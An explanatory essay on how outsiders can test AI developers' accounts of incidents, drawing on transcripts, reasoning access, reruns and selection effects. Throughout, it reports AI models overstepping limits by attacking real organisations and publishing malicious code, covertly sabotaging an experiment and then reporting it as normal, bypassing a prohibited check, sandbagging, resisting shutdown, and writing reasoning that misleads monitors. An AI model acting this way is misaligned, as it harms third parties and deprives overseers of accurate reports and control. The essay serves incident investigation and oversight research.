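# How outsiders can check AI developers' accounts of incidents

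## Developer accounts of AI incidents and what outsiders cannot see

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Most incidents that draw public attention involve large language models, which generate text and, increasingly, operate computers by themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI develop these models. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually publishes an account of what the model did and why. Some of these developer accounts concern oddities, such as a chatbot that kept bringing up one political topic. Others concern more serious events. In July 2026, for example, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

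An outsider is anyone who does not work for the developer, such as a researcher, journalist, victim, litigant, regulator or member of the public. Outsiders can sometimes establish what happened without the developer's help. Establishing why it happened is harder, because most accounts contain an intent claim. This is a statement that the model did, or did not, act knowingly and for a purpose, and it implies nothing about consciousness. A developer who writes that its model mistook a real company for part of an exercise is making an intent claim, and most of the records that could confirm or refute it belong to the developer.

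### The parts of a model run

At the start of a run, the model receives the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as what role the model should play. A business that builds a product on someone else's model writes its own standing instructions, which OpenAI now calls developer messages. The user's messages come next and set the task.

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before they answer or act. If the task calls for action, the model issues tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a web page or query a database. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding or a harness, carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reasons again and makes its next call, and this repeats until it produces a final output. The transcript is the record of all the inputs, outputs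 and tool calls in a run, along with the reasoning if someone kept it. Transcripts can be very long; one run that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 contained about 1,880 actions.

| Part of the run | Who normally holds it | What other people can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that wrote it | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| User messages | The user and the developer | Nothing, unless one of them shares them |
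| Raw chain of thought | The developer | A summary or nothing |
| Tool calls and results | The developer, or the customer who runs the agent | Traces in the logs of websites and systems that the agent reached |
| Final output | The user and the developer | Whatever appears in public, such as posts on a social network |

The raw chain of thought, before any summarising or editing, is often the evidence that bears most directly on a claim about intent, and even paying customers do not get it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, says that no setting returns the raw text. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on most recent models, an empty field. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can send back for the next step but cannot read. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse.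 OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under the terms in its *Reasoning models*, customers pay for reasoning text that they can see only in summary.

Outsiders used to have wider access to models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the later Claude 4 models returned summaries. Outsiders can still see the raw reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives programmers a convention for passing on this reasoning from the company's open-weight models, and notes that its hosted models do not offer the feature.

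Developers also keep transcripts for a limited time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. An outsider who learns of an incident three months late may find that nobody still has the transcript.

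When a model misbehaves inside its developer's own tests, no customer has even a partial copy of the records. The people affected may not know that anything happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The EchoLeak case, which Ezell and colleagues analyse, shows how much a missing transcript matters. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack but did not establish whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had identified the commands as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need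 to find out, including the model's reasoning, logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

Developers routinely publish some information about their models, mainly in system cards. A system card comes out with a model and reports its abilities, the tests it was given and the misbehaviour that testers observed. But it describes the model in general, and a particular incident may happen months after the card is published.

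### Four explanations for misbehaviour

Developers explain misbehaviour in four main ways. The simplest is that the model was following an instruction. When xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted.

Another explanation is that the model's environment misled it or was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this explanation. The test prompts stated that the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The company judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

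Incidents can also happen because training rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured outputs with creature words over outputs for the same tasks without them. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI thinks happened partly because it reused the models' own outputs as training material.

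The most serious explanation is that the model has a misaligned disposition, a lasting tendency to act against what its developer or user wants. In September 2026 Anthropic re-examined the incidents it had attributed to operational failure and found two such tendencies. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards. For example, an earlier model had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical.

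Anthropic gave two explanations for the same events within about two months. They conflict less than they might seem to, because the types of explanation overlap. In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The prompt was wrong about internet access, and the environment was misconfigured. Anthropic believes that the incident would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment. But the model also encountered many signs that the systems it was dealing with were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original tool calls, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly said the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. The misconfiguration explains how the model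 reached the internet, but not why it discounted the signs that the systems there were real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Misconfiguration cannot explain this incident, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

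OpenAI's account of its July incident, in which its models attacked a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, more openly combines explanations involving training, the test environment and the company's own precautions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites training that had reinforced reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. It also cites a test with 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly, and safeguards that the company had left switched off.

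Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes that includes the system's design, the circumstances of the task and the agent's errors in handling it. They warn that the line between system and circumstances can blur. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, groups misalignment, a misunderstood task and deception by a third party under one risk, that the assistant pursues the wrong objective. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of the three caused an incident.

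The explanations overlap partly because they answer different questions. "Training rewarded the wrong thing" explains where a behaviour came from, while "the model has a misaligned disposition" describes what the model is like now, so both can easily be true. A developer can also establish a disposition without finding its origin. Anthropic, for example, searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

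### Why the choice of explanation matters

Who gets blamed for an incident depends on how it is explained. If an instruction caused the behaviour, the fault lies with whoever wrote it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's statement that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. If the environment was at fault, the blame falls on whoever built and checked it. In Anthropic's case that included an outside contractor, Irregular, although Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. If the cause was bad training or a misaligned disposition, the blame falls on the developer. Even then, focusing on what a model did can draw attention away from what people failed to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own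 technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

How quickly a developer can fix a problem also depends on the cause. A company can reverse a bad prompt at once and close a stray internet connection almost as fast, but problems caused by training take longer to fix. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding tool. When the origin of a disposition is unknown, a developer can only try possible fixes. Anthropic added tests and alignment training, and its newer models do better, but it offers only a hypothesis about why.

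The two explanations differ most in what should happen next. If the environment explanation is complete, the behaviour should stop once the environment is fixed, and in July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that it would. If the model has a disposition to behave this way, the behaviour should recur wherever similar conditions arise, including in places where nobody has thought to look. Anthropic tested this by simulating such conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30%. Anthropic is reasonably unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour, but these results are hard to reconcile with a fault only in the environment.

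The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants investigators to ask what motives drove the misbehaviour, whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

### Who has the evidence and who has an interest

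The developer is best placed to answer questions about an incident. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It could also restart a model from the middle of a run with altered evidence and examine the model's internal activity. Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can do none of this for an unreleased model and very little of it for a released one.

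The developer also has the most to lose from how an incident is explained. Customers, regulators, courts and investors will treat a misconfigured test more kindly than a model that cannot be trusted. Anthropic's July account ended with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all flattering to Anthropic. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some findings, and omissions are hard to interpret from outside. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. That prompt would help show how far the instructions contributed to the incident. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt.

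Developers sometimes have an interest in a more alarming explanation, because a model that can break into companies is a powerful one. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, analysts wondered whether such disclosures double as marketing. A developer with an interest in the explanation can still give a true account. Anthropic's September reassessment was worse for the company than its July account, and in it Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Outside scrutiny may have helped, since the company found the transcripts containing the fourth incident while assembling material for METR.

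Critics have their own interests. A plaintiff seeking damages has a stronger case if the product was defective and the company knew. A rival gains when customers lose trust in a competitor, and a journalist gains more from a story about a model that schemed than from one about a model that was badly set up. An organisation that a model broke into has reason to defend its own security practices. METR argues for independent investigations and is an obvious candidate to conduct them. Like the developer, all these parties may be creating a selection effect by choosing which records other people see.

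Outsiders who want to check a developer account can turn to these sources:

- Published system prompts, the standing instructions that some developers post online.
- System cards and incident reports, in which developers describe their own models' misbehaviour.
- Mandatory reports, which developers must file with authorities in the EU and some US states.
- Chat logs from lawsuits, which the parties put before a court.
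- Records that victims, websites and users keep, such as server logs and saved conversations.
- Investigations by outsiders inside a company, such as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the product of six days at OpenAI.

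## What evidence would test a claim about a model's intent

A harmful action does not by itself show that a model meant to cause harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such events, gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may only have been trying to make a program respond faster, in which case a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately removing oversight, it will get around the filter too, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defences.

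The essay counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. It also lists ten cases of alarming behaviour with more innocent explanations. In one, the model DeepSeek R1 seemed to be deliberately doing badly on a maths test. It had been given a document about what would happen if it scored too well, and had often interpreted this as an instruction to underperform. In another, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when their instructions forbade it. The behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the instruction about shutdown took priority over finishing the maths problems.

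These cases were picked to make a point, so they show that innocent explanations are worth checking for, but not how often they are right. Some of the explanations are also not very reassuring. According to the essay, Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because its drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the risks. Anthropic later cited the same model's behaviour as an earlier example of recklessness, which it classes as a form of misalignment.

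### Five parts of an intent claim

"The model knew what it was doing" and "the model was confused" are both too vague to check. They are easier to test when split into narrower claims. Each narrower claim can be checked against different records, and each has competing innocent explanations.

| Part of the claim | Records that bear on it | Competing innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The model represented the rule or the harm | Prompts, tool results before the action, reasoning | It misread the instruction or believed that the setting was simulated |
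| It acted for an identifiable goal | Reasoning, and repeated runs in which the goal is easier or harder to reach | A trained habit produced the same action without regard to the goal |
| It persisted or changed route when blocked | The complete sequence of tool calls and error messages | Training had made it persistent in general, or it took the obstacle for part of the exercise |
| It concealed what it did | Its reports, compared with its tool calls, and its answers to direct questions | It misread what the report should cover, or imitated how other agents report |
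| It would have acted otherwise had the facts been different | Runs repeated with one fact changed | A habit, or imitation of other agents, produced the action whatever the facts were |

A rule can be in a model's prompt without affecting what the model does, so a published prompt shows that the model received the rule but not that it represented the rule when it acted. Signs of harm can also be present without the model recognising them. In its July account of the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic noted that such tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target would not be clear evidence to a model that the target was real. In the company's later experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the same evidence to be real. This shows that the model was able to recognise the signs but does not prove that it did so during the incident.

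Other runs of the same task can provide similar evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated workplaces and looked for misbehaviour. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of that simulation, it recognised that the notice to investors would understate the money left for them, and refused to send it. The refusal shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the problem from documents it had in both runs, but it may still have missed the problem in the run where it helped.

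It also matters exactly what the model is said to have known. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An account that says only that the model "knew" doesn't make clear that it knew the target was real but not that the attack was forbidden.

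An investigator can try to identify a model's goal by varying how hard it is to reach. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on telling misalignment from confusion, applies this method to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many errors that the check would reject, so the model had to choose between fixing them all and bypassing the check, which its instructions prohibited. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included complaints about how much work the errors would be.

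Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. If it had mistakenly thought that it was not supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model has a real disposition to choose less effortful actions. Such a disposition could be a trained habit, so goals and habits are not always clearly distinct. But a habit that responds to the amount of work involved predicts future behaviour in much the same way as a goal does.

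Persistence is easier to see in a full transcript than in an excerpt. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to register the accounts it needed to publish its malicious package, and tried other routes when one failed. That looks purposeful, but developers train agents to keep going when something fails, and the same persistence is useful in legitimate work. In Anthropic's third incident, an internal research model looked for a new target after its assigned one had shut down. When Anthropic reran the scenario with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. Much of its persistence seems to have come from having no approved way to stop.

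Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The result fits badly with a simple misunderstanding, because the model could follow the rule, and with a settled plan to break the rule, because a single sentence was usually enough to end the behaviour.

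Concealment is stronger evidence of intent, because a confused model has little reason to hide anything. In the clearest example from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment in a fictional research project. After its objections failed, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that the run had completed normally. It had reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions. An outsider who saw only the report would have found nothing wrong, and one who saw only the tool calls might have mistaken the change for an error.

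The innocent explanation would be that the model thought a summary of operations did not need to mention the change. Gemini did give itself that reason, but only after considering whether to disclose the change, so an oversight is unlikely. It is harder to rule out that the model was playing along with a test. Gemini carried out covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs of the scenario in which it said it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the other 8. That is too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

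A failure to find concealment is weaker evidence about intent than a discovery of it. In the Kimi study, the researchers let the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A model with something to hide should choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, and Kimi never did. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that the model might have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to cover it up. A competent misaligned model would also prefer situations where it could plausibly deny bad intentions. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence of their actions. Yet when investigators asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers that it believed operators would not read, and in 13% of other answers.

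The remaining part of the claim, that the model would have acted differently if the facts had been different, is the hardest for an outsider to test because it requires running the model again. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

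That is strong evidence against the July explanation, but does not completely refute it. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued on its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model did respond to the difference between real and simulated systems, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

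Experiments like these can mislead. Changing one fact may accidentally change another, and a factor may seem irrelevant because another is producing the same behaviour. The wording of a prompt can also strongly affect the behaviour. In one case from the essay, removing an instruction for Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its own situation and ability to pursue its goals cut its rate of blackmail in a simulation from 86% to 18%. When several agents work together, an investigator would also want to remove the other agents' messages to see whether the behaviour continues without an example to imitate. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance of Claude, so imitation of other agents is an unlikely explanation there.

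Nobody can directly observe the true reason for a model's action, so *Model Incrimination* relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion. These experiments must not share a weakness. Claims about what a model knew and what its goal was often both rest on its written reasoning, so if that reasoning is unreliable, agreement between the claims adds little evidence.

### Whether "intent" is the right word

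Some researchers object to describing models in these terms at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) critically examines claims that AI systems are "scheming", which researchers use to mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The term combines claims about secrecy, planning and goals, so people can easily mistake evidence for one of them for evidence of all three.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also raises a more basic objection, which it credits largely to the researcher Jack Lindsey. A language model may lack the fairly coherent motives that people usually have. It might have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another. One part of its network could drive a behaviour while another part represents disapproval of it. The text it produces may also have causes in the underlying model that have little to do with the assistant character users talk to.

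In reply, the essay defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. This resembles what philosophers call the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it does. Someone who rejects even this definition can still test all five parts. For example, they can check whether a model's report omitted an action, or whether adding a fact changed the outcome of a rerun, without agreeing on what to call the result.

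The objection still limits what investigators can conclude. When Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 run and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged this shortly after the model committed to its plan. This fell to around 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time the model published its package. There is no single answer to whether the model knew this during that run, so investigators should specify which point in the transcript a claim about intent refers to. If a model's motives are not coherent, a well-supported explanation of one incident may also be of little use in predicting the next.

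### Causes and records in the framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

A developer's account usually has to explain more than the model's part in an incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three types of factor, adapting methods that aviation and other dangerous industries use to investigate accidents. One such method classifies causes at several levels, from the organisation's decisions down to the error in the cockpit.

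System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, and they can cause whole classes of incidents. Even the company can find them hard to identify. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

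Contextual factors are specific to each use of an agent and concern how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests prevents the lookup.

Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm, and usually result from the other two types. An agent can fail to notice or understand something, choose badly, or carry out its choice badly. A coding assistant that is adding payments to a website might overlook existing code or fail to understand that subscribers need to be billed every month. It might also decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or forget to handle errors. Ezell and colleagues stress that these are observable flaws in behaviour and imply no human-like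 mental state.

Disputes about intent are mostly about which cognitive error occurred. The model may have misunderstood its situation ("it thought the company was part of the exercise") or made a bad decision ("it realised the company was real and carried on"). Under the framework, either account can be true alongside a contextual factor, such as an open internet connection, and a system factor, such as training that rewarded finishing by any means.

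To find out which factors were involved, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers and the companies that deploy their models should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Kind of information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
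|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documents such as the system card, and non-sensitive settings needed for a rerun | Documents on design, training and testing, a log of changes for each version, and arrangements for secure access to the system |
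| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version, functions, instructions and access requirements, and what user data it collects | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it got access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

One proposal is to keep complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation is needed. Companies could keep logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. For serious incidents, investigators may need access to the same version of the model that was involved, in the same environment, for example by working on the developer's premises.

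Even complete logs may not be enough to rerun an incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the message history and copies of the agent's files as the minimum, and notes that outside services the agent used may have changed since. Another language model can simulate those services' responses, as one did in some of Anthropic's experiments, but the agent may then behave differently.

A report that followed these recommendations exactly would give outsiders much more information than they usually get. Public incident databases, which rely on news coverage and voluntary submissions, generally lack all three kinds of information. But such a report would support few conclusions about how the model would have behaved in other circumstances, because that evidence comes from the reruns. The developer also normally decides which parts of the logs to redact.

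### How much a selected transcript proves

The effect of selection can be worked out with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a model broke a rule in 20 separate runs, either knowingly every time or through the same error every time. An outsider considers the two explanations equally likely. Each transcript has a 0.6 probability of containing a remark that the action is out of scope if the model broke the rule knowingly, and a 0.05 probability if it erred. Under either explanation, the transcripts are independent of one another.

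If the outsider sees one randomly chosen transcript and it contains the remark, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Odds of 1 to 1 become 12 to 1, or a 92% probability that the model acted knowingly. If the transcript does not contain the remark, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability falls from 50% to 30%.

Now suppose the developer reads all 20 transcripts and publishes the most innocent-looking one. Even if the model broke the rule knowingly, the chance that all 20 contain the remark is 0.6 to the 20th power, which is less than 1 in 25,000. The developer will almost certainly have a clean transcript to publish whichever explanation is true. The ratio is therefore about 1, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the published transcript.

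A critic who publishes the worst of the 20 has a similar advantage. If the model acted knowingly, the critic is almost certain to find the remark at least once. But if the model erred, the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

| How the outsider came to see the transcript | Contains the remark? | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model acted knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Yes | 12 | 92% |
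| Chosen at random | No | 0.42 | 30% |
| Most innocent of 20, chosen by the developer | No | About 1 | 50% |
| Worst of 20, chosen by a critic | Yes | 1.56 | 61% |

The critic's transcript could be identical to the one chosen at random and still be much weaker evidence. An outsider needs to know how many transcripts there were and how one was chosen before they can tell which row of the table applies.

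Publishing all 20 transcripts solves the problem and can reverse the impression that a selection gives. With these numbers, six or more transcripts containing the remark would favour a knowing violation, and fewer would favour an error. If only three contained it, a critic could print just those three and make them look damning, but the full set would put the probability of a knowing violation below 0.1%. If releasing everything would expose private data, a developer could release a random sample, ideally drawn by someone else.

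Real probabilities are much harder to get than invented ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building pairs of models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake, and checking whether investigators can tell them apart. In a rough version, one model had a hidden task of sending money to an email address that differed by one letter from the correct one. For the other model, the researchers altered the context so that the wrong address appeared correct. Comparing how often a given remark appears in the two sets of transcripts would give a rough likelihood ratio for that remark. Real transcripts from one model are also unlikely to be fully independent, so 20 of them may provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

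Lynch and colleagues disclose that they searched for failures, refined their scenarios against particular models and opened each part of their study with the clearest transcript they had found. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario that would affect it. But they also ran the sabotage scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and published all 240 transcripts, so readers can check how typical the Gemini transcript is. It is fairly typical of Gemini, but ten of the other 11 models never acted covertly, and Kimi K2.6 did so once.

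A sample of incidents can also be misleading when nobody intends it to be. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original run is weaker evidence than it seems that the model cared whether the company was real. Automated searches can also be biased. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Incidents collected this way would include too few cases in which a model had convinced itself of something like this.

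### Six questions of increasing difficulty

Outsiders need different evidence for different questions about an incident, and the later questions in this list usually require more help from the developer:

1. Did it happen? The logs of an affected website or company may be enough to answer this.
2. In what order did it happen? This takes timestamped records, preferably from both the agent's side and the side of the systems it reached.
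3. Under what instructions did the model act? The answer is in the system prompt and user messages that were in force at the time, which may differ from any published later.
4. What reasoning did the model state? Only the raw chain of thought shows this in full, and there is a separate question of how far to trust it.
5. Does the behaviour recur when conditions change? An investigator needs the same version of the model and a close copy of its environment.
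6. What in training caused it? This requires training data and records of training runs, and ideally the ability to train a model again with something changed.

In July 2026, METR published a more detailed set of questions for outside investigators in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*.

Answers to the first three questions rarely confirm a claim about intent, but they can sometimes refute one. If a developer says that its model stopped as soon as it discovered its mistake, a victim's log showing activity after that point would contradict the claim. If a critic says that the model defied an order, the prompt may contain no such order. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, for example, the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. That weakens any claim that the models disobeyed an explicit limit, although it does not excuse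 attacking a company they had recognised as real.

Investigators can use a model's stated reasoning to form hypotheses about what it knew and wanted, then test them by changing the conditions. An outsider with only the original Mythos 5 transcript could have noticed that the model was explaining away good evidence, but could not have shown that stronger evidence would barely change its behaviour.

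A claim about a model's intent can be well supported even when the role of training in the behaviour is unclear, as with the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Anthropic found examples of this reasoning in training records, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but that does not show what caused it.

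## What a model's written reasoning shows about its intent

A model's chain of thought is the most direct evidence available of its intent, because the model writes it before acting and the writing can affect the action. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so it can use the text to work through a hard task. A tool call shows what the model did, while the reasoning may also show what it knew and which alternatives it rejected.

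Some questions about intent are almost impossible to settle without reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the example of a model that does badly at safety research, where its actions alone cannot show conclusively whether it is underperforming on purpose or lacks the ability. A model's reasoning can also contradict what it tells people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier Claude model to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning.

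AISI relied on the model's raw reasoning to investigate the July 2026 incident in its own security tests. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project maintained by a real person, whom it described as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) call the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident. They also note that the reasoning comes from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how anyone could verify it.

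### Raw reasoning, summaries and quotations

| Form | Who usually gets it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The developer, and investigators whom it invites | Redacted passages, and anything the model did not write down |
| Summary by another model | Users and paying customers | Hesitations, exact wording and details that seemed unimportant |
| Selected quotations | The public, and regulators who rely on the developer's written report | Everything that the person choosing them left out |

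A summary of a model's reasoning can be accurate and still omit the evidence that matters most for judging intent. In one simulated rerun of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it would be "polluting a thread a real user is active in". It then wrote a reminder to be careful, but decided that the setup was "presumably staged". A summary stating that the model believed the setup was staged would be defensible, but it would omit that the model had just described a real user as active in the thread.

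Quotations preserve a model's wording, but they may not be typical of its reasoning because someone chose which ones to publish. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their excerpts for clarity from a small number of random examples, and they report the frequency of each behaviour separately. Few published quotations come with information about how they were chosen and how often the behaviour occurred.

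Investigators invited by a developer get to read a model's raw reasoning on terms negotiated with that developer. At AISI and Anthropic, a small number of researchers could read the unredacted transcripts of the incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a pilot in which several developers gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Access can be brief. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It could not see the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning about whether it was being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

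Even the raw text may need interpreting. When OpenAI published reasoning from agents that had interfered with its monitoring, it added what it called plain-language interpretations. Davies and Bearman presume the company thought the originals were too hard to read. Outsiders who rely on such interpretations are trusting the developer's reading of the evidence as well as its choice of which evidence to publish.

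### Whether the reasoning reflects what drives the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer. Experimenters test for this by looking for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, answer yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a plausible argument each time.

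Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. The researchers asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings its reasoning mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

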